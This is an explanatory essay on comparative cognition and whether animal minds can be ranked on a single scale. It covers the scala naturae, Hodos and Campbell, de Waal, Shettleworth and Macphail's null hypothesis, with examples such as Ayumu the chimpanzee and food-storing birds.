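# Frans de Waal and comparative cognition researchers on ranking animal minds

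## The ladder of nature and what ranking minds would require

The ladder of nature, or *scala naturae* in Latin, is the old idea that all living things stand in a single order from lowest to highest, with humans above the other animals. Biologists stopped using it to describe how species are related once they accepted Darwin's theory of evolution. People still apply it to minds, calling a chimpanzee cleverer than a dog and a dog cleverer than a fish, as if every animal had a place on a single scale of intelligence. Researchers in comparative cognition, the study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and decide, investigate whether such a scale exists.

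The best-known critic of the scale is the primatologist Frans de Waal (1948–2024), who argued in *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016) that each species has a mind suited to its way of life. Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has urged researchers to start from the problems animals face in nature, such as finding food and mates, and to compare the mechanisms that solve them. Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, challenged the scale on opposite grounds, arguing in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987) that experiments had revealed no differences in intellect among vertebrates, except between humans and the rest.

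### From Aristotle to the phylogenetic scale

Aristotle set out the idea of a ladder of nature in the *Historia Animalium*, in the fourth century BC. He wrote that nature passes from lifeless things through plants to animals in steps so small that nobody can say exactly where one kind ends and the next begins. Medieval Europeans called the scheme the Great Chain of Being. Marino (2003), in *Has Scala Naturae Thinking Come Between Neuropsychology and Comparative Neuroscience?*, lists its usual levels: inanimate objects at the bottom, then plants, invertebrates, vertebrates, humans and angels, often with a deity at the top. The levels were fixed, and a higher level meant greater perfection, so the scheme ranked creatures by worth as well as complexity.

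The theory of evolution should have ended the idea of a ladder of nature. Darwin wrote "Never say lower or higher" in the margin of a book, but he often failed to take his own advice, according to *Rise of the planet of the moralists 3*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts. He followed it least when he wrote about minds. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, point out that Darwin discussed animal minds by their similarity to the human mind, and called the difference between humans and the higher animals "one of degree and not of kind". That wording suited Darwin, who needed to show that a human mind could have evolved from an animal one, but it also invited readers to ask how close each animal came to having a human mind.

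George Romanes, Darwin's friend and student, surveyed animals from snails to humans in *Animal Intelligence* (1882), drawing largely on anecdotes. Dewey (2007), in the textbook chapter *Early Comparative Psychology*, explains that Romanes assumed all animals think in the same way and differ only in how fast they learn, which made it reasonable to rank them by speed of learning. Psychologists came to call this ranking the "phylogenetic scale", a name that makes it sound as if it were based on evolutionary descent. Even C. Lloyd Morgan, who warned in 1894 against reading human thoughts into animals, worded his warning in a way that presupposes a ladder. His rule forbids crediting an act to a higher mental faculty if one "lower in the psychological scale" would explain it.

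Psychologists were still ranking animals on a scale well into the twentieth century. Harry Harlow wrote in 1958 that animals' abilities on learning problems would correspond roughly to their positions on the phylogenetic scale. In 1965 M. E. Bitterman, who ran learning experiments on animals from goldfish to monkeys, described the changes that appear "as we ascend the phyletic scale" (quoted by Macphail).

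### Hodos and Campbell's argument

William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this way of speaking in a 1969 paper, "Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology". Their argument starts from the fact that lineages split and then change separately. A diagram of ancestry, or phylogenetic tree, therefore has living species at the tips of its branches and their common ancestors at the forks. A rat and a cat are like distant cousins. Both descend from an early mammal that was neither, and their lineages have had the same length of time to change since they split. No cat descended from a rat, as Dewey puts it, and no human descended from a chimpanzee.

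Psychologists of the time often compared animals in series such as rat, cat, monkey, human. No member of the series is the ancestor of the next, so the series does not trace a line of evolution, and Hodos and Campbell concluded that contrasts between such distant relatives "do not permit generalizations to be made about the evolution of intelligence".

If cats beat rats on some task, their scores alone don't show how the difference evolved. The common ancestor may have been as poor at the task as a rat, in which case the cat's lineage improved. It may have been as good as a cat, in which case the rat's lineage lost the ability. Or it may have resembled neither. To choose between these histories, a researcher needs evidence from other branches, preferably from close relatives of the species in question. Anyone who pictures species on a ladder will not notice that this evidence is missing,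 because they already treat the rat as a stand-in for the ancestor.

Hodos and Campbell also objected to the idea that evolution has a destination. They quoted lines by Ralph Waldo Emerson in which a worm, "striving to be man", climbs through "all the spires of form". Their answer, which Marino reproduces, is that primates are only one of many vertebrate lines that have evolved and survive today.

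This explains the charge in their title. In their view, psychologists who compared whatever animals were convenient, without considering descent, had no theory to guide the comparison. The complaint has persisted. Brodbeck and Brodbeck (2015), in *It's just evolution*, see a similar complaint in Shettleworth's later question, "Where is the comparison in comparative cognition?"

Hodos and Campbell were right about descent. Leadbeater and Thornton write that modern evolutionary biologists reject a linear scale with primates at the top and treat every living organism as the end point of its own line. They think remnants of the scale linger in the study of animal minds because the field grew out of psychology, which is mainly concerned with the human mind.

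It is less clear how much this settles about minds. A phylogenetic tree records which species share ancestors, not what any of them can do. One could rank the species on it by body weight, placing whales above shrews, without implying that whales descend from shrews. Species might likewise differ in memory, reasoning or even some overall ability. Macphail thought Hodos and Campbell's criticisms were justified but still defended Bitterman's choice of animals. Fish, reptiles, birds and mammals have long been separated and live in very different surroundings, so they are the obvious animals to compare when testing whether any two species differ in intellect.

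Distantly related species can also have similar abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of western scrub jays, which remember what food they have hidden, where and when, and cuttlefish, which appear to remember their meals in much the same way. The two lineages split more than 550 million years ago, so the ability may well have evolved twice. A researcher interested in memory would then have reason to group jays with cuttlefish, despite their distance on the evolutionary tree.

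### Grades without a single line of descent

Some psychologists defended ranking on the basis of this kind of grouping. They call progressive evolutionary change anagenesis, and a grade is a level of organisation or ability that species on separate branches can reach independently. In *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, Greenberg (1995) accepts that the old ladder is outmoded but holds that comparative psychology had a theory all along, the classification of behaviour by grade, which does not depend on who descends from whom. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had similarly written in 1976 that a series running from fish to monkey to human is worth studying, even though it does not reflect true descent and has an "inevitably subjective basis".

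Assigning animals to grades requires a measure. Two that Greenberg favours are complexity and brain size relative to body size. Peter Saunders and Mae-Wan Ho proposed measuring complexity by the number of different types of component an organism has, which they said would give "a practicable partial ordering of species". For behaviour, Greenberg relies on the psychologist T. C. Schneirla, who ranked animals by plasticity, roughly how far their behaviour can change. Schneirla and Ethel Tobach distinguished five levels. Animals on the lower three (taxis, biotaxis and biosocial) respond only to what is physically present, while those on the upper two (psychotaxis and psychosocial) can also deal with absent things.

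Researchers disagree about where to draw the lines between levels. Tobach and Schneirla put all primates on the psychosocial level. Greenberg thought this ignored too much variety and divided the level into three, for primates without language, apes that have learned to use some language, and humans. The top of the scheme is therefore sorted by language, a human accomplishment. Greenberg concedes that classification is always somewhat arbitrary and that many orderly arrangements are possible. This greatly weakens the scheme if its aim is to show which animals stand higher.

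Greenberg's appeal to usefulness is weaker still. He offers rodent toxicity tests as evidence that comparisons across the old scale are fruitful, since they can predict human reactions to a drug even though rodents and humans are only distantly related. These comparisons are useful because the rodent's body reacts as a human body does, which doesn't rank either species above the other. Campbell and Hodos returned to the subject in 1991 and complained that evolutionary scientists could not even agree on what anagenesis means.

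In 1987, Macphail accepted that if one species could solve a wider range of problems than another, it could reasonably be called more intelligent. But he saw little value in assigning the two to different grades unless researchers could rule out that their intelligence had evolved along different paths. He also thought it seriously misleading to treat the less capable species as a model of the other's ancestors.

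### What a ranking of minds could mean

The idea of a ladder conflates three claims that require different evidence. The first is that living species descend from one another in a line, which Hodos and Campbell refuted.

A ranking of species on one task is much narrower, covering only how well they do on a particular test under particular conditions. Such rankings plainly exist, and humans do not always come first. Dewey remarks that a bloodhound would rate far above a person on a test of recognising odours. There could be a separate scale for every kind of intelligence.

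A ranking by overall intelligence would place each species by a single quantity that sums up its performance across many tasks. People usually mean this kind of ranking when they call one animal smarter than another, and many scientists take it seriously. Barton and Barrett (2025), who are critical of the idea, describe it in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* as part of the dominant approach in comparative psychology. By their account, researchers treat general capacities for flexible behaviour and problem solving as varying continuously across the tree of life, and have recently grouped these capacities under one "General Intelligence".

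A small example shows what it takes to turn results on single tasks into an overall ranking. Suppose that three species take a test of spatial memory and a test of social learning, each marked out of ten. The scores are invented. The last two columns each combine the two scores into one figure, the first with a weight of 0.7 on spatial memory and 0.3 on social learning, and the second with the weights reversed.

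| Species | Spatial memory | Social learning | Overall, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Overall, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

A ranks as the most intelligent species when spatial memory has the heavier weight, but B ranks first when social learning does. With equal weights, they tie at 6.5. The animals' performance is the same in every column, and we cannot determine from their scores which weights to use.

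C scores below both A and B on both tests, so it comes last under any positive weights. Mathematicians call this kind of arrangement a partial order. One species ranks above another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. If each does better on some test, as A and B do, neither ranks above the other. A partial order is still a real ranking for the pairs it covers, so someone who says that all comparisons of animal ability are meaningless has to explain what is wrong with putting C below A.

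C's position below both A and B, unlike the overall figures, also does not depend on the scale used to mark each test. If the examiners marked social learning out of twenty and doubled everyone's score, B would beat A at equal weights by 10.5 to 8.5 purely because the units had changed, but C would still be below both. C's position does depend on which tests are chosen. If the examiners added a test of smell on which C scored ten and the others scored two, C would no longer be below either of them. The more varied the tests, the fewer pairs of species we should expect in which one is at least as good as the other on every test.

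A researcher who wants to turn a partial order into a full ranking has to defend a set of weights or show that the various tests draw on one common ability, in which case the weights would matter much less. Hodos took up the second possibility in a commentary printed with Macphail's 1987 article. He pointed out that no single test measures general intelligence, and that even in humans, psychologists infer it from correlations among scores on many different tests. Doing the same for animals would require results on many abilities from every major group, but most of the data then available came from rats, monkeys and pigeons. He advised his colleagues to study specific abilities and leave general intelligence until they could measure it.

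## De Waal and Shettleworth: minds shaped for different lives

De Waal and Shettleworth both did roughly what Hodos advised, setting general intelligence aside and looking at specific abilities. They also thought evolution gave them reason to expect those abilities to differ between species.

### De Waal's bush

De Waal held that natural selection shapes mental abilities just as it shapes the length of a wing, and he called the study of minds on this basis "evolutionary cognition". Each species faces its own problems, and the individuals that solve them best leave the most offspring, so species with different ways of life should evolve different mental abilities. Bownds (2016), in *Are we smart enough to know how smart animals are?*, excerpts a review in which the anthropologist Joan Silk gives one of de Waal's examples. Black-capped chickadees store seeds in hundreds of places a day. They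 remember what they put where, and which stores they have already emptied, because a bird that forgot would starve before spring. Primates evolved in the tropics and never needed such a good memory for hidden food.

De Waal pictured animal cognition as a bush with branches going in all directions. He told Mirsky (2016), in *Different Minds*, that asking whether he was smarter than an octopus was as silly as asking whether a rose is a better plant than an oak. He thought people overlook bats' echolocation because they cannot do it themselves. He preferred the word "cognition" to "intelligence" because cognition includes what an animal's senses take in. In *To Each Animal Its Own Cognition*, an essay in The Scientist about his book, he borrowed the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it. The *Umwelt* of an eyeless tick, waiting on a grass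 stem for the smell of a passing mammal, has little in common with a human's.

### Unfair tests

A test is anthropocentric if its task, materials or standard of success was designed around human abilities. De Waal argued that such tests had led researchers to underestimate many animals.

De Waal's clearest example is the gibbon. Experimenters laid several strings, one attached to food, on a flat surface to see whether an animal would pick up the right one. Gibbons hardly tried, and researchers concluded that gibbons were less intelligent than other primates. But Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* explains that gibbons have hooklike hands, which suit them for travelling through trees and make fine manipulation hard. When the researcher Benjamin Beck raised the strings to where gibbons could grasp them, they did as well as other primates. Both versions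 required the same reasoning, so the first result must have reflected the gibbons' hands. Psychologists use the term "contextual variable" for anything other than intellect that affects a test score.

The evidence about elephants and mirrors is thinner. In the mark test, researchers paint a spot on an animal's head where it can see the spot only in a mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to touch the spot, they infer that it recognises itself. An early study of two Asian elephants found no self-recognition, but its mirror was fairly small and out of reach of the elephants' trunks. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror 244 centimetres square that they could touch and try to look behind. They painted a visible cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible one on the other side, to check whether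 the animals were reacting to the smell or feel of the paint.

One of the three, Happy, passed. She touched her head on or near the visible cross twelve times while at the mirror or shortly afterwards, and never touched the side with the invisible mark. Maxine and Patty failed, and when the researchers repeated the test later, none of the three touched the visible cross.

Plotnik and colleagues note that fewer than half of chimpanzees pass in some studies, and that an animal which covers itself in mud may not care about a little paint. That is plausible, but much still depends on one elephant's behaviour on one day. The researchers also changed the mirror's size and distance at the same time, so they could not tell whether either had caused the earlier failure. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, later tested body awareness without a mirror.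 An elephant stood on a mat tied to a stick and had to hand the stick to an experimenter, which it could do only after stepping off the mat. The elephants stepped off significantly more often in these trials than in control trials where they did not need to.

The gibbon case is convincing because Beck redesigned the test. De Waal sometimes explained away a poor score without any such test. He told Mirsky about a task in which monkeys and chimpanzees had to tell objects apart by touch. The monkeys kept going for 100 or 200 trials. Two young chimpanzees did well for 10 or 20, then lost interest and tried to play with him, so their scores were lower. De Waal explained this by saying that they were more intelligent than the monkeys. Their early trials show that they understood the task, but not that they stopped because they were intelligent. A researcher who can always blame failure on boredom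 will never discover that an animal lacks an ability. De Waal was also ranking chimpanzees above monkeys on the kind of scale he rejected.

### Ayumu and the numbers

De Waal's most striking example is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who seemed to beat humans at a memory task. Researchers at Kyoto University taught three mother chimpanzees and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order, wherever they appeared on a screen. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa then compared Ayumu and his mother, Ai, with nine university students.

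Each trial began when the participant touched a white circle. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared at scattered positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The participant then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. A random guess would succeed once in 120 attempts. The shortest display lasted about as long as a single eye movement, which left no time to look around the screen.

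Ayumu got about 80 per cent of trials right however briefly the numerals appeared. The students also got about 80 per cent right when the numerals appeared for 650 milliseconds, but only about 40 per cent at 210 milliseconds, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. Ai scored below the students' average, so the result doesn't show that chimpanzees in general have better memories than humans.

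The comparison also favored the chimpanzees, who had worked with numerals for years and each did ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student did one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) showed that two people could match Ayumu's accuracy with practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported in 2010 that two trained students had clearly beaten him.

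Ayumu may still have an advantage with longer lists. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online, and about 170 people played. Of those who did well with five numerals, 66 came within five per cent of Ayumu's score at 210 milliseconds or less. But with nine numerals at that speed, the best player succeeded in only 18 per cent of 174 trials, even though the numerals always ran consecutively from 1, which made the game easier than the Kyoto version. Roberts and Quillinan cite reports from Kyoto of 80 per cent accuracy with eight numerals.

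De Waal told Mirsky that Ayumu could recall nine numerals shown for a fifth of a second. In the 2007 study, however, Ayumu saw nine numerals only in a different task, where he could look for as long as he liked and squares covered the rest once he touched the first numeral. Matsuzawa writes in *Primate Memory* that humans who practised this task many times improved, but none matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy.

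De Waal also expected Ayumu to beat humans with 15 numerals. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023), in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, extended the training to 19 numerals, but they tested humans only on the version that didn't test memory, so the prediction remains untested.

Even if Ayumu's advantage is real, it may be weak evidence about working memory as a whole. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) reviews a wider range of evidence and estimates that chimpanzees can hold about two items in mind, and adult humans about seven. It places chimpanzees level with children of four or five.

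If the advantage holds up, humans do not come first in this kind of memory, just as they do not in smell, but this leaves open who would lead an overall ranking. Ayumu's skill also gives little support to the idea that minds fit ways of life. De Waal guessed that chimpanzees need to memorise escape routes through branches at a glance, though he admitted that this was "pure speculation". Matsuzawa suggested that they need to keep track of attackers in a fight.

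### Anthropodenial and its critics

De Waal thought that many scientists resisted evidence of animal intelligence because of what he called "anthropodenial", a refusal in advance to credit animals with humanlike mental traits. He accused them of changing the standards animals had to meet. In *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, an extract from the 2016 book, he recalls that people had long assumed that apes imitate, as the verb "to ape" shows. Psychologists then defined a more demanding "true imitation" and declared that only humans could do it. Researchers also used to think that other primates were bad at recognising faces. De Waal explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Animal smarts* that researchers had tested the animals on human faces, and that the animals performed well once they saw faces of their own species.

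In *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, Smits accuses de Waal of replacing the dogma that animals are unthinking machines with a new dogma that no fundamental mental difference separates them from humans. Smits objects to de Waal treating this second idea as a fact to illustrate, not to the idea as a hypothesis.

De Waal wrote that continuity between species "ought to be the default position", at least for mammals. A default is harmless if evidence can overturn it, and biologists rely on one whenever they study fear in rats to treat human phobias. But de Waal also defined intelligence as "the successful application of knowledge about the world" and added that all animals have some. Defining intelligence this way doesn't show how much the minds of different species have in common.

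Some psychologists have argued for a sharp break between humans and other animals. De Waal quotes David Premack, who wrote that humans have every cognitive ability and can apply each to any subject, whereas animals have only a few, each tied to a single goal. Marc Hauser guessed that the mental gap between humans and chimpanzees would prove wider than the gap between chimpanzees and beetles.

De Waal called this outlook "Neo-Creationism", because in his view it accepts evolution for the body but not for the mind. He pointed out that human and ape brains have the same regions and neurotransmitters, while a beetle's brain is clearly different from both. He granted that humans are special in some ways, but compared these differences to the tip of an iceberg whose bulk is everything humans share with other primates.

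This is a good answer to anyone who simply assumes that humans are unique, but it does not refute Premack or Hauser. Similar brains need not produce similar minds, and a large mental change over a few million years would still be evolution. Read and colleagues accept that human brains are continuous with those of other apes, but argue that a larger working memory could have given humans qualitatively different abilities, meaning ones that depend on a mechanism other apes lack. De Waal's own theory makes this hard to rule out, because if natural selection could give bats a form of perception that no primate has, it could also have given humans an ability that no other ape has.

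Language is the obvious candidate for a gap between humans and all other animals. De Waal accepted that human symbolic communication is unique, but Silk complains that he played down its importance for thought and ignored work by developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke. Even if Silk is right, that gap alone would not justify ranking all species on a single scale, because it would not settle whether a dog ranks above a fish.

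### Shettleworth's ecological programme

Shettleworth proposed choosing what to test more systematically. Mercado recounts in *Where Is the Cognizing in Comparative Cognition?* that, in her 1993 paper, she urged researchers to stop concentrating on "other species doing things that people do" and to study problems that are "important in nature". Her textbook *Cognition, Evolution, and Behavior* defines cognition as all the ways animals take in, process, store and act on information. By that definition, an ant finding its way home is as valid a subject as a chimpanzee using a tool. This approach, called cognitive ecology, studies mental abilities in relation to the environment where a species evolved and lives.

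Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, show why the environment matters. Some of these larger fish live nearby, while others are visitors that may leave. Researchers devised a similar task in which they offered an animal two equal portions of food and took one away unless the animal ate it first. Adult cleaner wrasse easily learn to start with that portion, according to Inference's *The Smart Set*, a review of de Waal's book. Capuchin monkeys, orangutans and half the chimpanzees tested still had not learned to do so after a hundred attempts.

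Wrasse and apes differ in so many ways that it is hard to be sure why the fish did better. Shettleworth favoured comparing close relatives with different ways of life, and food-storing birds suit this well. Clark's nutcrackers, members of the crow family, bury tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and live on them through the winter. Scrub jays and Mexican jays also store food but depend on it less. If selection has improved the nutcracker's memory for places, nutcrackers should beat these jays at remembering locations, but there is no reason to expect them to be better at remembering other things, such as colours.

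Deborah Olson, Alan Kamil and colleagues tested this prediction in 1995 with four species: nutcrackers, pinyon jays, scrub jays and Mexican jays. In one task, a bird saw a spot light up on a screen and, after a delay, had to peck a spot in a different place. The other task worked in the same way with colours. Nutcrackers did best in the place task, but in the colour task pinyon jays and Mexican jays did better than nutcrackers and scrub jays.

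The colour task guards against contextual variables. If nutcrackers had done well with places only because they were hungrier or calmer in the apparatus, they should have done well with colours too. Nutcrackers therefore rank above Mexican jays on memory for places and below them on memory for colours, a real case of the pattern illustrated earlier with species A and B.

### Are the birds' memories really specialised?

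Macphail and the biologist Johan Bolhuis criticized this research in 2001. They reviewed experiments on food-storing birds and found that storers did not consistently outperform non-storers on spatial tasks. Contextual variables could explain some of the differences that did appear. They also argued that what an animal uses its memory for does not explain how the memory works. A nutcracker might find its seeds with the same general learning system that other birds use.

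Shettleworth, Kamil and two colleagues replied in 2002 that critics had misdescribed their approach. The four researchers used an animal's way of life to predict where differences would appear, and did not claim that it explained the mechanism. An adaptive specialisation is a mental ability shaped by selection for a problem in a species' own way of life. It does not have to be a separate device in the brain. It may be a quantitative difference, in which two species share a mechanism but one uses it more effectively.

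In a study published the same year, Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton avoided some of the difficulties of comparing species by comparing populations within one. Black-capped chickadees from Alaska, where winters are harsh, stored more food than those from Colorado and did better on a spatial memory task, but not on an equivalent colour task.

Macphail and Bolhuis had a strong case against inferring a separate memory system from a bird's feeding habits. Their objection does less to weaken the claim that species can change rank when the task changes. But results are inconsistent across many studies, so it is unwise to rely too heavily on any one of them.

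Mercado complains more broadly that three decades of the ecological programme have produced no significant advance in understanding cognition. Researchers still sort animal minds into memory, attention and perception, categories people first devised to describe themselves. They also give too little weight to individual experience. Some of the most surprising discoveries came from highly unnatural tasks, such as teaching dolphins a gestural language or showing numerals to chimpanzees, which revealed an ability in Ayumu that nobody would have found by watching chimpanzees look for fruit.

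This last point is a fair warning against testing animals only on problems they meet in the wild. Mercado's argument from a 2018 survey by Stephen Lea and Britta Osthaus is weaker. The survey found that dogs perform much like wolves, cats, horses and several other mammals. Mercado takes this to mean that current tests are too crude to pick up differences, but the animals may have similar abilities. Mercado's alternative doesn't support the ladder either, since it includes looking for ways of thinking that humans lack.

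### Where the two part

Much of de Waal's evidence consists of animals doing things people do, such as using tools, planning ahead and recognising themselves. Shettleworth wanted to move away from this kind of research. In a 2010 paper, she also defended "killjoy" explanations, a term she took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. These explain an apparently clever act by simple processes, such as associative learning, in which an animal learns that one event goes with or follows another.

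Keepers at the National Zoo in Washington hung fruit out of reach of an elephant named Kandula and gave him sticks and a sturdy box. Kandula ignored the sticks, kicked the box until it was under the fruit, and stood on it. De Waal saw this as evidence that elephants can use tools if they have the right ones. An elephant smells with its trunk, so holding a stick gets in the way of smelling the food.

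In 1984, Robert Epstein and colleagues published an experiment with pigeons that looks very similar. They trained the birds to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck a toy banana. When they hung the banana out of reach and left the box elsewhere, the pigeons pushed the box under the banana and climbed up. The birds had never done the whole sequence before, but they had learned each part. To tell whether Kandula worked out something new, we would need to know what he had already learned about boxes.

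Shettleworth pointed out that simple processes also explain much of what humans do, and she did not intend such explanations as a way of ranking animals lower again. But if the same few processes explain the behaviour of pigeons, elephants and chimpanzees, their minds may differ much less than de Waal's image of a bush suggests.

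## Macphail's null hypothesis and the case for one general intelligence

Macphail thought that pigeons, elephants and chimpanzees did not differ in intellect at all. He based this on a survey of experiments on vertebrates, which he published as a book in 1982.

Macphail's argument starts from the undisputed fact that species get different scores on the same tests. Contextual variables such as eyesight, hands or hunger could explain each of these differences. He pointed out that species are already known to differ in such ways, whereas it is disputed whether they differ in intellect. Experimenters cannot make conditions equal either, since it makes no sense to say that a goldfish is exactly as hungry as a rat. Because no experiment had ruled these explanations out, he thought researchers should adopt the null hypothesis, or default assumption, that all non-human vertebrates have the same mental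 mechanisms and use them equally well.

In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), Macphail defended his null hypothesis against the ecological view that each species' learning abilities evolved for its own way of life. He argued that animals learn many laboratory tasks unlike anything in their natural surroundings. If each species had only specialised abilities, it would be a strange coincidence that such different animals learn these tasks in such similar ways.

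Macphail suggested that associative learning accounts for most of vertebrate intelligence. Causes produce effects in every environment, so any vertebrate would benefit from a mechanism that registers which events occur together. He conceded that the evidence hardly justified giving association such a large role, and defended the idea mainly because it was parsimonious.

Macphail made an exception for humans because they can solve far more kinds of problem than other animals. He attributed this to an inborn capacity for acquiring language, above all grammar, which he thought associative learning could not produce. Several teams had tried to teach language to apes, dolphins, sea lions and a parrot, but none had persuaded psychologists in general that its animals had mastered grammar. His scheme therefore has two levels, with humans above all other vertebrates.

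The journal printed replies alongside his 1987 article. The linguist Derek Bickerton asked why, if a frog is as intelligent as a dog, nobody trains pet frogs to fetch twigs. He agreed with Macphail about language but thought that animals do form a scale, based on how varied and flexible their behaviour is. The psychologist Edmund Fantino thought Macphail was applying a double standard. If a goldfish's failure could always be due to the test, so could a chimpanzee's failure to learn grammar, and a consistent null hypothesis would include humans.

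### Goldfish, rats and pigeons

The dispute over serial reversal learning illustrates Macphail's argument. An animal chooses between two options, such as left and right, and finds food at only one of them. Once the animal learns which one, the experimenter moves the food to the other option, and keeps switching. Rats make fewer errors as the switches go on, but Bitterman at first reported that goldfish did not improve. Turtles improved like rats when the options differed in position, but not when they differed in appearance, which seemed to place them between fish and rats.

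This result would have been important if it had held up. Rats and goldfish form simple associations in much the same way, so the rats would have needed some further mechanism that goldfish lacked. But Bitterman later withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve. Colombo and Scarf (2020) recall in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* that he had raised the possibility in 1965 that the test conditions caused the goldfish's failure. He proposed repeating a test at several levels of hunger, with different rewards and so on, to see whether the failure persisted. Few researchers have done so, because it takes a great deal of time.

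The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh interpreted the evidence differently. He accepted that goldfish could improve, but in experiments he published with Cauty in 1971, rats improved more than pigeons, and pigeons more than goldfish. That would be a quantitative difference, though contextual variables could still explain it.

Contextual factors are harder to blame for differences in performance between close relatives. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, cite a 2007 experiment in which pinyon jays beat both scrub jays and Clark's nutcrackers on reversal tasks, whether the options differed in colour or position. Nutcrackers had outperformed pinyon jays at remembering locations, so which of the two species does better depends on the task, even when both tasks are spatial.

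Bitterman had another case against equality. Rats that were used to finding 256 food pellets at the end of an alley slowed down when the reward dropped to 16, and ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to four did not slow down. Bitterman first took this to mean that fish do not form expectations, but dropped that explanation after finding evidence that they associate one stimulus with another.

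The difference in behaviour remained. Macphail replied that even rats do not always react this way to a reduced reward, for example when they run for sugar water and the experimenter weakens it. Bitterman answered that monkeys, chimpanzees and opossums show the effect while toads and turtles behave like goldfish, so the mechanism may have evolved in an ancestor of birds and mammals. A pattern across so many species is more persuasive than a single failure. Still, the animals that fail are all cold-blooded and may simply care less about a smaller meal.

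Macphail's caution proved justified in the case of pigeons. In 1985 Mackintosh and two colleagues argued that crows and their relatives can learn a general relation, such as "same", while pigeons learn only about particular items. In a typical test, a bird sees one shape and must then peck whichever of two others matches it. If it has learned the rule, it should also succeed with shapes it has never seen.

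In 1997 Anthony Wright showed that the outcome depended on how often pigeons had to peck the first shape before the other two appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all failed with new shapes, while those that pecked it 10 or 20 times succeeded. Colombo and colleagues found in 2003 that even 20 pecks were not enough if the birds had trained with only two shapes. Two shapes make only four possible displays, which a pigeon can memorise one by one, but three make twelve, and learning the rule becomes easier than memorising them all. With three shapes and enough pecks, the pigeons did as well with new shapes as monkeys had.

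### Is failing to find a difference evidence of equality?

Several of the 1987 commentators thought Macphail had mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence of equality. The physiologist Horace Barlow wrote that Macphail could say only that nobody had demonstrated differences, a much weaker conclusion. Andreas Elepfandt, a biologist, added that experiments too poor to reveal differences were also too poor to test the null hypothesis. Researchers had rigorously tested less than one per cent of vertebrate species.

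The neuroscientists Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss complained that the null hypothesis made research one-sided. When a species fails a test, researchers alter the test until the animal passes and then declare the species equal. But the animal may pass the new version without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Pigeons, for instance, at first did worse than rats in a maze where they had to remember which arms they had already visited. They matched the rats after experimenters changed the maze and the training, and Macphail welcomed this result as support for his view. Timothy Johnston, another commentator, pointed out that the new training was extended and specially graduated.

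Journals may make species look more alike than they are by rejecting studies in which animals fail. Thomas (1987), in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, describes giving rats 300 problems in which they had to pick the odd object out, with five attempts at each. The rats did better than chance by their second attempt at a new problem, so they could evidently perceive the objects and wanted the reward. They never did better than chance on first attempts, which suggests that they learned which object was rewarded without grasping the concept of oddity. A journal rejected the study, and both the editor and a reviewer mentioned its negative results.

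Thomas's design partly meets Macphail's challenge because it uses an animal's success at an easier task to rule out other reasons for its failure at a harder one. Bastos and Taylor recommend the same approach, together with Bayesian statistics, which compare how probable the result would be under each hypothesis. This comparison can distinguish good evidence that an animal lacks an ability from too little evidence to tell, which a conventional significance test cannot do.

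Suppose an animal must choose between two cups. If it has the ability in question, it will be right 75 per cent of the time, and if not, 50 per cent. A score of two out of four would be only 1.8 times as likely without the ability as with it, so it is very weak evidence. A score of 10 out of 20 would be about 18 times as likely without it. A conventional test would find neither score significantly better than chance.

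This answers the objection that Macphail had no positive evidence for equality, because researchers can now measure how strongly a result supports it. It doesn't solve the problem of contextual variables, because an animal that could not see the cups properly would also get 10 out of 20.

### What is left of the null hypothesis

The psychologists Michael Colombo, Damian Scarf and Thomas Zentall later edited a collection of papers on Macphail's claims. In their editorial, *Macphail Revisited* (2021), they report that virtually all the contributors accepted that there are no qualitative differences between species, but most rejected his claim that there are no quantitative differences.

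The agreement on qualitative differences is weaker than it sounds. Bastos and Taylor, who contributed to the collection, wrote that researchers had not tested the question enough to answer it, because they had concentrated on whether any kinds of thought are unique to humans. Much of the other evidence consists of abilities found in unexpected animals, such as number skills in fish. These discoveries show that animals have more in common than people once assumed, but not that every species has every ability.

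Bastos and Taylor's own examples make it hard to distinguish quantitative from qualitative differences. In one test, a researcher hides food in a container, moves the container behind several screens and then shows the animal the empty container. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can work out where the food must be. Lemurs cannot, though they succeed when they can see the food being moved, so they must be motivated and able to follow the task. Bastos and Taylor call this a quantitative difference, but if lemurs cannot do it at all, it looks more like a qualitative one.

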